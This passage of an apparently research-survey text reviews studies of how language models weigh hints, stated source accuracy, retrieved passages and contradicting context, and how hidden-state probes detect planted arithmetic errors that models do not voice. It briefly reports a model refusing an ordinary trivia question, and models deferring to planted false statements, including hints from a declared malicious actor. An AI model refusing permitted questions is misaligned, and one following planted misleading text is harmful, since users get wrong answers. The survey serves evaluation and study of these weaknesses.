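The models can move away from an option when the prompt rejects it directly. After a professor said "the answer is not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Their difficulty seems to be turning a percentage into a weight. When no accuracy was stated, "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of X by an average of 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma. By the formula, those increases would be right for sources with 79% and 73% accuracy, respectively. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44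 in both models.

Discounting the stated figures can't explain this, because a model that discounted them would barely respond to the hints. Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded the models for following hints. When they rewarded a small transformer for following hints on artificial questions, it learned to follow even a source that carried no information. They couldn't test this explanation in Qwen or Gemma because they lacked the training records.

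Gemma 3 12B instead responded too strongly to the stated accuracy. When that figure rose from 50% to 70%, the model's switching point rose by 1.97 in log-odds, but the correct increase was 0.85. The two experiments differ in model size, number of options and whether the model reasons before answering, and any of these could explain the different results.

A source's stated accuracy also doesn't show how useful the source is to a particular model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested nine models of roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, giving them proposed answers. A wrong value close to the truth raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems the models almost never solved alone. It lowered accuracy to 40.8% on problems they always solved alone, so no fixed level of trust works well in both cases.

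A source's errors are especially harmful when the model is prone to the same ones. When Llama-3.1-8B's own most common wrong answer was proposed to it, the model accepted it 94% of the time, far more often than comparable wrong values. This is partly rational, since a proposal should be more convincing if the model already finds it plausible. But Kawada and Kellis also found that models give their prior beliefs too little weight when they weigh a proposal. An ideal observer would give a weight of 1 to its initial preference between the proposed value and the truth, measured in log-odds. The measured weights were 0.20 to 0.65. For Gemma 4 E4B, the weight was 0.60 when a user proposed the value and zero when a tool did.

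Guo and colleagues found weights close to 1 in a similar analysis. This may be because their models reasoned before answering, whereas Kawada and Kellis read the answer's token probabilities directly.

A source's stated accuracy is a reasonable starting point if nothing else is known about the source, but a model should discount it when the source is likely to make the same mistakes as the model. People also find this kind of correction hard. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants relied too much on overconfident advisers and only partly adjusted for their inflated confidence.

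### The same claim in different words

Most advice comes without a percentage, so its wording has to indicate how reliable it is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (July 2026), Du, Wastl and colleagues worded each of 3,462 false claims, such as London being the capital of France, in 19 ways. They gave these to 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the true facts. They counted a model as following a claim only if it then accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

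Averaged over the models, six kinds of wording worked significantly better than chance would predict: child-directed speech ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), commands such as "Remember that", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions, and emotional appeals. Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, weak claims with "might", and questions worked significantly worse.

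Some of this ranking reflects correct reading. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so it gives a model little reason to accept that claim. A model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be following the supposition. Child-directed speech and emotional appeals are more worrying, because they add no evidence. Kawada and Kellis found a similar effect with arithmetic. All nine models were more likely to accept a wrong value after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", although anyone can type either phrase.

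Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed false claims less often than base models, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 18 percentage points more often. This is some evidence against Kumaran and colleagues' suggestion that training on human preferences may make models defer too much when contradicted. But every claim in the test was false, so a model that ignored all users would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether the less persuadable models are better at judging claims or just resist all claims more.

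### Scientific findings, one at a time

Scientific findings don't come with a known likelihood ratio either, but researchers can check whether a model's changes in belief are the right size on average. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, from October 2026, does this with biological hypotheses, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and states the probability of the hypothesis after each. The model never sees the experiment that tested the hypothesis, whose result serves as the right answer.

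The study measures each change of belief in decibans:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Decibans measure how much a belief changes, which is different from the weight of a belief measured in coin tosses. A change of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten, and a change of three roughly doubles them. On a two-option question, opposing advice with 70% accuracy should lower the odds of the first answer by 3.7 decibans. The dog's hint moved Qwen3.5-2B by about 10 decibans.

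If a model starts with similar beliefs about two groups of hypotheses, then raises one group by 5 decibans and barely moves the other, the first group's odds of being true should be 5 decibans higher. The researchers fitted a slope to this relationship, which is 1 when updates are the right size and lower when they are too large. None of the models was small. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. Updates by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, whose sizes are not public, were also too large, but by less. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reward based on the Brier score raised its slope to 0.89.

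Random variation in the stated probabilities would also lower the slope, because part of each update would be noise rather than a response to the finding. Another test presents the same supporting and refuting results separately and together. Together, they should move the belief by the sum of their separate effects. Without training or reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B missed this sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost six in the odds. After training with the Brier reward, the error was below 1 deciban.

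A model could forecast well and still update by the wrong amount. A version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained to output a probability directly instead of writing it had the best Brier score of all the models (0.177), but its slope was only 0.41. It was also the most influenced of the trained versions by whichever finding came first.

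## Using retrieved passages

In practice, models usually receive evidence as documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from text it never memorised. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, concludes that models of up to 7 billion parameters mostly can't use these passages, even when the search is perfect. RAG should otherwise help small models most, because they store the fewest facts.

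### Questions a model can and cannot answer alone

Pandey tested SmolLM2-360M and the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5, all compressed to 4 bits. Half of the 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Each model first answered every question without a passage. For each model, Pandey labelled the questions it got right as "known" and the others as "unknown". The 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly, and SmolLM2 only 1.3%.

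To separate the models' failures from the search program's, Pandey then put a passage containing the text of the answer first in the prompt. This was possible for 756 of the questions, using a collection of 500,000 passages of 100 words each, which covers about 2% of English Wikipedia. In another condition, the models received the results of an ordinary search by meaning. Pandey scored replies by exact match, which requires the whole reply to equal the reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation.

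| Exact matches | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, ordinary search | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown, answer-containing passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known, ordinary search | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, answer-containing passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

When given a passage containing the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 14.6% of its unknown questions correctly. Lenient scoring, which also accepts a right answer inside a longer sentence, raises this to about 21%. The model answered 58.4% of its known questions correctly with the passage, so adding it made the model miss more than four in ten of the questions it had got right alone.

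### Errors and prompt variants

A program sorted the 2,588 failures in which the passage contained the answer into six types. The most common was "irrelevant generation", a reply with no meaningful overlap with the passage. It made up all of SmolLM2's failures and 61–73% of the Qwen models'. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in (Denmark), the 3-billion-parameter model described Jutland as a body of water. Refusals made up 24% of the largest model's failures and 7% of the 3-billion-parameter model's. In one case, the 3-billion-parameter model refused to answer a question about who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*.

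Some replies named the wrong person, such as Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. In another 7–8% of the Qwen models' failures, the reply differed from the reference answer only in format. For example, one reply gave the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887 to 1889, but the reference answer was just "1889".

Pandey also tested three prompts on the 3-billion-parameter model, using 200 questions and passages retrieved by ordinary search. The model's exact-match score was 12.0% with the standard instruction to answer from the context, 12.5% when it was allowed to ignore unhelpful context, and 9.0% when the passages were added as "reference material" with no instruction. Without passages, it scored 19.5%.

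This test provides some of the best evidence for Pandey's view. The search found a passage containing the answer for 70 of the 200 questions. The model answered 26 of those 70 correctly without passages and between 13 and 20 with them. These passages are more likely to be on topic, because a search for the question returned them. However, the sample is small, and exact-match scoring penalises the wordier replies that a passage may encourage.

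Llama-3.1-8B, which ran uncompressed, also did worse with ordinary search on 200 questions. Its exact matches fell from 24.0% to about 17%. Its average F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, also fell, from 34.5% to about 25%, so format alone doesn't explain the drop. But Pandey never gave Llama the answer-containing passages, so Llama's results support the claim that poor search results do harm but aren't evidence that small models can't use good ones.

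### A passage can contain an answer without supporting it

Pandey counted a passage as containing the answer if the answer's text occurred in it. If the answer to a question about Jutland is "Denmark", this test also counts passages that mention Denmark but say nothing about Jutland. Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and two of the paper's figures suggest that many do.

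The first is coverage. A 2% sample of Wikipedia has about a 2% chance of including the article a given question is based on. Other articles repeat some of the same facts, but they are unlikely to cover three quarters of the questions.

The second is how rarely the search found these passages. In the paper's per-dataset figures, the top 20 results included the answer's text for about 34% of the questions. (The main text gives 22.9%, which is the average if you include a third question set where the search found nothing.) So for more than half of the 756 questions, a search by meaning put no passage containing the answer in its top 20. A simpler explanation than search error is that many of these passages had little to do with the question, though search programs do miss relevant text.

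If so, some of the "failures" were sensible. A model that has to answer from a passage about something else should say that it can't determine the answer, which Pandey counts as a refusal. A model that answers from memory instead will produce text that doesn't overlap with the passage. In HotpotQA, a single 100-word passage will also rarely contain both of the facts that a question combines.

Pandey repeated the analysis without the lowest-scoring 15% of passages, and the results changed by at most one percentage point. A change this small would also happen if unsuitable passages were common among the other 85%.

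### What one success shows

The losses on known questions have a separate problem, because Pandey called a question known if the model got it right once, with one prompt. Models answer some questions correctly with one wording and wrongly with another, so any change of prompt would make some of these answers wrong.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly with any given wording, and always gets another 60 wrong. With the first prompt it answers 20 correctly, and these are counted as known. With a second prompt and no passage, it would get about 10 of those 20 right, along with about 10 of the 80 "unknown" ones. It would seem to have lost half of its knowledge and learned 12.5% of what it didn't know, although its accuracy stayed at 20%. For Pandey's largest model, 18.5% of the questions were known. It answered 58.4% of those correctly again, along with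 14.6% of the unknown ones.

The example is extreme, but it shows why the overall change is a safer measure than either half. With answer-containing passages, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 percentage points overall, and the two smaller Qwen models gained about 4 and 5 points by the same calculation. With ordinary search, all three models lost between 1 and 3 points.

A few additional conditions would separate the possible causes:

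| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Any change of prompt changes some answers | Ask again without a passage, in different words |
| Extra text distracts the model | Add an unrelated passage of the same length |
| The passage doesn't support the answer | Have people check that a reader could answer from it |
| The model had only guessed right | Call a question known only after repeated successes with several wordings |
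| The reply is right but wordy | Have a person or a second model mark the meaning |

### Results with better passages

Small models do much better when the passage answers the question. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how models use context, also took questions from Natural Questions, but paired them with the original paragraphs that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. Each prompt included one paragraph and some worked examples. For comparison, other prompts used a different paragraph from the same Wikipedia page.

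| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy with an irrelevant paragraph | Accuracy with the annotated paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | 84.2% |

Every model, including the smallest, scored 29 to 33 points higher with the annotated paragraph than with an "irrelevant" one. The scoring was lenient, since a reply counted as right if its first token matched any token of the answer. This inflates the scores in both columns but can't explain the difference between them. Some of the "irrelevant" paragraphs may also have contained the answer, which would make the true benefit larger.

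*OKBench* (2025), an automatically generated benchmark, found even larger gains. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models Pandey tested, answered 7% of its open-ended questions correctly without a passage and 87% with the passage containing the answer. Llama-3.2-1B went from 3% to 75%. Nobody checked these passages by hand, and passages made for a benchmark may be unusually easy to use. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested very small models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were more accurate with the original paragraphs than with text from their training data that contained the answer, though both helped. Pandey's 4-bit compression may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.

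For slightly larger models, the amount of surrounding text matters. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. On an artificial task, they had F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.995 when given only the necessary evidence, and did worse when the same evidence was part of a long text. On questions based on HotpotQA, however, the full text was better than a few retrieved pieces (0.73 against 0.59 for Qwen2.5-14B), apparently because the pieces often left out a necessary fact.

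Pandey's claim that small models can't use evidence is therefore too strong, but the claim that passages distract them has better support. When Hagström and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B an irrelevant paragraph, its answer began with the same token as it did without the paragraph only 31% of the time. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 52%, so larger models have the problem too. Having the model first judge whether the paragraph was relevant raised Qwen2.5-7B's figure to 73%, but lowered its accuracy with annotated paragraphs from 76% to 66%.

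There is also some evidence that weaker models fail to use good passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) separated cases where the context was enough to answer the question from cases where it wasn't. Models with lower baseline accuracy, such as Gemma 2, often gave a wrong answer or none even when the context was sufficient.

### How researchers build a conflict

A passage may also contradict what a model learned in training. Most studies create such conflicts by taking a fact the model knows and replacing the answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, wrote "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Others replace a name throughout a real paragraph, or have a language model write a fluent passage that supports the false claim. In these studies the false statement comes from outside the model, though it can also be an error planted in the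 model's own earlier steps.

A false statement in the prompt conflicts with a model's memory only if the model has stored the original fact. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore first tested 31 open models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same facts without the false statements. Models in the older Pythia family with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors in a set of questions about books. When such a model repeats the false author from the prompt, it has no stored answer for the prompt to override. Most models above 1 billion parameters could name the capitals they were asked about.

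Artificial conflicts are much more common in test sets than in practice. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) collected claims from fact-checking sites and searched the web for evidence. Two people judged each of the 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence. About half of the evidence took no clear stance or wasn't enough to settle the claim. A model that reads search results will face inconclusive evidence more often than a direct contradiction.

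### What decides the winner

Larger models tended to keep the memorised answer more often in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. Of the 31 models, 17 also kept the memorised answer clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot. Training after the base stage had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 models and increased it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

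The prompt's wording mattered more than any of these. After the false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer if the prompt continued as a question and answer. It gave the memorised answer 71% of the time if the prompt continued with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time if it continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". None of these continuations indicates whether the statement is true. All the models received raw text without their usual chat formatting, so the exact figures may not apply to a chat assistant.

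Hagström and colleagues found a similar difference between prompts in tests where the conflicting evidence was a single false sentence. Qwen2.5-7B followed the false sentence 26% of the time with a bare prompt and 99% with a better one. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 26% to 96%. An experiment with only one prompt could therefore make either model appear to mostly ignore such evidence or almost always follow it.

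Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens also made all 31 models follow the context more often, by a median of 19 points. Part of this increase may be due to length or repetition rather than coherence. The Pythia models followed the false claim at least 85% of the time when it was stated twice, although the repetition added no evidence. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells before the question raised the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia's rate of following the claim from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate in many Qwen3 and Ministral models.

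In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) proposes that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed a contrary text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes this gap to the quality of the text and separates three situations: a document alone, a document that contradicts an answer the model has already given, and an instruction that specifies which source to use.

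The tests used five large models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false document 99% of the time when it saw only the document, and 85% when it had answered first. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar preference for a visible first answer in Gemma 3 12B. However, when Claude had answered first, the prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which might itself make a model less likely to follow the document. Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document, and 6–71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

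How well a model knows a fact affects its resistance to persuasion mostly after it has given an answer. At that point, Llama 4 Maverick gave up 85% of its answers about obscure subjects and 54% of those about famous ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this property predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's database entry as the measure, but the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

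### When following the passage is a mistake

Resistance to retrieved passages is unfortunate when the facts change over time, because those are the facts on which a newer document is most likely to be right. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions. A model that learned "Argentina" should switch to "Spain" when a passage reports that Spain won the 2026 final. It should not switch to "London" when a passage names London as the capital of Poland, because a model that did would be easy to mislead with planted text.

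We can use Bayes' rule to decide whether a model should keep its answer or follow a document that contradicts it. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the document is right 90% of the time. If the model was 99% confident in its answer, the odds in favor of that answer fall from 99:1 to 11:1, so the model should keep it with 92% confidence. If the model was only 60% confident, its confidence should fall to 14%, and it should follow the document.

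Many benchmarks count every answer that follows the passage as a success, even when the passage is false. When Hagström and colleagues replaced the correct answers in Natural Questions paragraphs with false ones, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the false answer 63% of the time and GPT-4.1 54%. The small model did better on their measure of context use, but GPT-4.1 gave the original, correct answer more often (25% against 16%), which many users would prefer. Fair scoring would require stating how reliable the passage is and measuring how sure the model was without it.

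### Measuring how far a context moves an answer

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, propose a targeted persuasion score, whose simplest version is the change in the probability of one chosen answer:

score = P(answer | context and question) − P(answer | question)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a model gives "Portuguese" a probability of 90% as the official language of Brazil and "French" 2%. After reading "The official language of Brazil is French", it gives them 55% and 40%. The score for "French" is 0.38, although the model's top answer is still "Portuguese". In a test of Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions of this kind, contexts that changed the answer to the false one generally scored higher, but some contexts that left the original answer in place also had high scores.

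An earlier paper, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024), used the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the context. This measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a sentence that moved the model from Portuguese towards Spanish could score as high as one that moved it towards French.

The targeted score can also use the distances between answers such as ratings from 0 to 9. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models nine positive film reviews and one negative one. The negative review had more influence in first or last place than in the middle, especially in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but the ratings the models wrote didn't show this. When all the reviews agreed, several together moved Qwen2.5-7B about as far as a single review did on average. That may be reasonable for a rating, but the effects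 of independent reports of a fact should add up.

In practice, Nguyen and colleagues calculate the score from the next token only, so it can't separate two answers that begin with the same token. It also gives equal changes in probability the same score, even when they require different amounts of evidence. A rise from 50% to 80% and a rise from 1% to 31% both score 0.30, but the first requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 (6 decibans) and the second a ratio of about 44 (16.5 decibans).

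## Detecting a corrupted step without correcting it

A model that works in steps relies on earlier results in its context as well as on passages from outside. If one of those results is wrong, every later step may build on it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk planted such errors in arithmetic problems in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026). A probe on the models' hidden states detected the errors almost perfectly but didn't predict which ones would make the final answer wrong.

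### A wrong result in the context

The researchers generated 500 problems of two to four steps from 12 templates, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. They wrote the earlier steps themselves and presented them to the model as its own previous replies. Each problem has a clean version and one to three versions with an error, for a total of 1,400 traces, 900 of them corrupted.

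In one trace, the context contains 3 + 3 where it should have 3 × 3, so the model reads 6 instead of 9. If the next step is to take a third of that result, the right answer is 3, but a model that relies on the context will answer 2. Any later steps in the context also use the wrong number, so they are consistent with the error.

The five kinds of error are using the wrong operator, adding 1 to the right result, multiplying it by ten, confusing units such as hours and minutes, and swapping a percentage for its remainder (70% for 30%). The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, which was tested with and without its reasoning mode.

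### Detection and failure prediction

Goel and colleagues trained the probe to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones, and the detection AUROC measures how well it does this. The failure-prediction AUROC uses only the corrupted contexts and measures how well the probe's score separates failures from the rest. A corrupted context counts as a failure if the model gets the problem right with the clean context but wrong with the corrupted one.

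| Model | Detection, probe | Detection, best token signal | Failure prediction, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The token signals are six measures based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, such as their entropy. None reached 0.70 for detection.

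The text the models wrote was even less informative. Without reasoning mode, they never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, they gave values near zero or near the maximum, and Goel and colleagues report that low-confidence and high-confidence answers were wrong about equally often.

The researchers had also preregistered the hypothesis that an error would do more harm if the probe kept detecting it. They expected the share of steps above the probe's alarm threshold to predict failure better than the probe's highest score on any step. Neither measure predicted failure in any model. In the later repair experiment, the probe raised an alarm on 96–100% of the corrupted traces, so both measures probably varied too little between traces to predict failure.

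The probe detected errors in Qwen3-4B about as well with reasoning mode on as with it off, but turning it on lowered the model's accuracy from 29.1% to 12.8% with clean contexts and from 27.9% to 1.2% with corrupted ones. Replies to corrupted contexts averaged only 89.5 tokens, which is very short for reasoning mode, so many may have ended before the model reached an answer. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself makes planted errors more harmful.

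### Why failure prediction was near chance

The failure scores come from the detection probe, which was trained to separate clean from corrupted contexts and so may not rank the corrupted ones by how much harm they do. The result therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about failure.

The test also had few failures to predict. Goel and colleagues' percentages fit 86 problems per condition (29.1% is 25 of 86). The models solved only 23–31% of the problems even with clean contexts, so at most about 27 of the 86 could count as failures. With so few failures, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.07, so the test could have missed a modest ability to predict failure. The paper's definition of non-failures also includes problems the model gets wrong whether the context is clean or corrupted, so it groups cases where the model resisted the error with cases where it couldn't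 solve the problem.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's own written reasoning, cut off the rest and had the model continue. They used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so a wrong answer afterwards was probably due to the planted step. In Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe trained to predict these wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.78.

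Part of that score may come from the probe recognising hard tasks. With wrong numbers planted, Gemma answered wrongly 3.9% of the time on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 64.5% of the time on harder multi-step arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 12% and 78%. A probe that only detected the type of task would therefore beat chance.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a probe to predict failure from the hidden state after the first layer, using prompts with missing, replaced or misspelled text. It also reached an average AUROC of 0.78, across five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hidden states can evidently help predict failure when a probe is trained to do so.

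### Does the model know about the error?

Goel and colleagues describe their result as "knowing but not saying". To know that 6 is wrong in the example, a model would have to compare it with the product of 3 and 3. A probe could distinguish clean contexts from corrupted ones without that comparison, because the two contain different digits and sometimes different units.

Two controls address this. The first keeps all versions of a problem together in either the training data or the test data. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003, so the probe had not just memorised individual problems. But the test problems still came from the same 12 templates and the same fixed lists of numbers, so the probe could still have detected errors from unusual results.

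In the second control, the researchers trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC was 1.00 for wrong units and for results multiplied by ten. The lowest AUROC in any test was 0.916, for results that were too large by 1. Goel and colleagues consider these off-by-one errors the best evidence for a general representation of corruption, because the wrong number is so close to the right one. However, if the templates mostly produce round results, adding 1 would make many of them look odd.

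The scores at the lowest layers suggest that much of the signal comes from the tokens themselves. A probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer had an AUROC of about 0.91, although the model had not yet done any arithmetic.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from computation because a probe on the last token alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 at this stage. But if every prompt ends with the same token, that token's vector can't distinguish the prompts. After one layer, the probe's AUROC rises by about 0.4, which could happen if a single attention step copies information about the digits to the last token. The further improvement to 0.99 may reflect real checking, but testing this would require a baseline that uses only the prompt's text, like Kazei's.

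Detection that depends on the model's own arithmetic seems to appear in much later layers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes to predict whether Gemma 2 2B was about to get a three-digit addition wrong. The probes were near chance in the early layers, and most were over 90% accurate in the last ones. Other probes could usually predict the correct first digit from the late layers even when the model wrote a different one.

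Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, explain how a model can compute a sum and still accept a wrong one. They tested four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short solutions, such as one stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 13 apples. All four models could compute the sums with 100% accuracy. To detect errors, certain attention heads in the lower and middle layers check whether the digits of the equation's result match those of the final answer. If both are 16, they detect no error. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of the pairs of right and wrong solutions correctly when only one of these numbers was wrong, but only 12% when both were.

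The correct result becomes readable only in the higher layers, after the check. Bertolazzi and colleagues raised accuracy on the consistent errors by about 81 points by adding a hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 1. In Goel and colleagues' longer traces, later steps also agree with the planted error, so a check for matching digits could miss it in the same way. The best experiment would use the same numbers in clean and corrupted contexts, so that 6 is right after 3 + 3 in one problem and wrong after 3 × 3 in another.

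### Three repairs

Goel and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm. When its score passed a threshold, they tried one of three repairs:

1. **Reprompting** adds an instruction to recheck the work.
2. **Regeneration** deletes the previous step, has the model write it again, and continues from the new version.
3. **Branching** samples four versions of the current step and keeps the one with the lowest probe score.

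The table shows how many of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers each repair corrected and how many of its right answers each repair made wrong. Reprompting is not included because it did neither.

| Planted error | Traces | Regeneration: rescued / broken | Branching: rescued / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Result too large by 1 | 13 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Result multiplied by 10 | 9 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
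| Wrong operator | 16 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Percentage swapped for its remainder | 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 65 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

Goel and colleagues prefer branching because it rarely breaks a right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rescued four answers and broke none. But in Qwen2.5-3B, regeneration had a larger net gain than branching, five answers compared with three. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. If a repair were equally likely to rescue or break an answer, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur in 38% of sets of five changed answers, and a four-to-zero split in either direction in 13% of sets of four. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the repair by the kind of error, but acknowledge that their groups of 9 to 16 traces are too small to establish this.

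After regeneration, the probe flagged only 32–39% of traces, but accuracy hardly improved. The researchers think the information the probe detects may not be what causes the wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that accuracy had little room to improve. The researchers report that planted errors lowered the models' accuracy by 4 to 8 points (although the figures for Qwen3-4B differ by only 1.2 points), so a perfect repair could recover about that much. Regeneration's net gain of five answers in 65 is 7.7 points, which is within that range.

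The branching test also lacks a comparison with choosing one of the four versions at random. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using whole solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained a probe for Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether a written solution was right, and it had an AUROC of 0.956 on new problems. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. When the probe was used to choose among 12 solutions to each problem, 62% of the choices were right, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for choosing the most common answer.

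A probe with such a high AUROC can still fail at choosing between solutions because its scores mostly reflect how hard the problem is. Choosing well requires separating right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe's scores for these differed by only 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed.

Sun and colleagues had more success with reprompting, using a probe trained on Gemma 2 2B's own errors. The probe flagged 200 steps in grade-school word problems, of which 178 were wrong and 22 right. The researchers told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. This corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 right answers unchanged. The model repeated the other 157 errors or replaced them with different wrong results.

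### Readable information and used information

Goel and colleagues claim only that the corruption is readable, not that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for a probe that predicts whether Gemma 2 9B will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement when told to lie. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responds to them.

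Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both the probe's ranking and the model's. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both changed 13% of the model's answers, while removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%. A similar comparison on statements not used for the rankings gave a smaller difference, 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did.

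Steering results are also mixed. Jia and Mu pushed Gemma's hidden states along their probe's direction, but this had no more effect than pushing in random directions. A stronger push along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 continuations that had followed a planted error.

Yuan and colleagues go further and call the error signal "diagnostic, not causal", because four attempts to use it failed. In the most drastic attempt, they mixed hidden states from correct solutions in equal parts with those from new solutions, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. An intervention that stops the model from producing correct answers can't show whether the signal normally matters. Bertolazzi and colleagues succeeded with the layer-22 state, which shows that information a model fails to use can become useful when moved to an earlier layer.

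### More certain of a false answer

Misleading text can also change the uncertainty that a monitor would rely on. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (AAAI, 2026), Zhou, Medina and Chawla tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar1-9B, a model designed mainly for Arabic. They gave the models questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions with no passage, a correct passage or a false one, and sampled 15 answers each time.

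They then selected questions that a model usually got right alone and usually got wrong with the false passage. Although the passage contradicted the models' original right answers, all three models' uncertainty scores tended to be lower for the false answers than for the right ones, most clearly in Gemma. In *MisleadQA* (2026), false context led six models to give a planted answer on 75% of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

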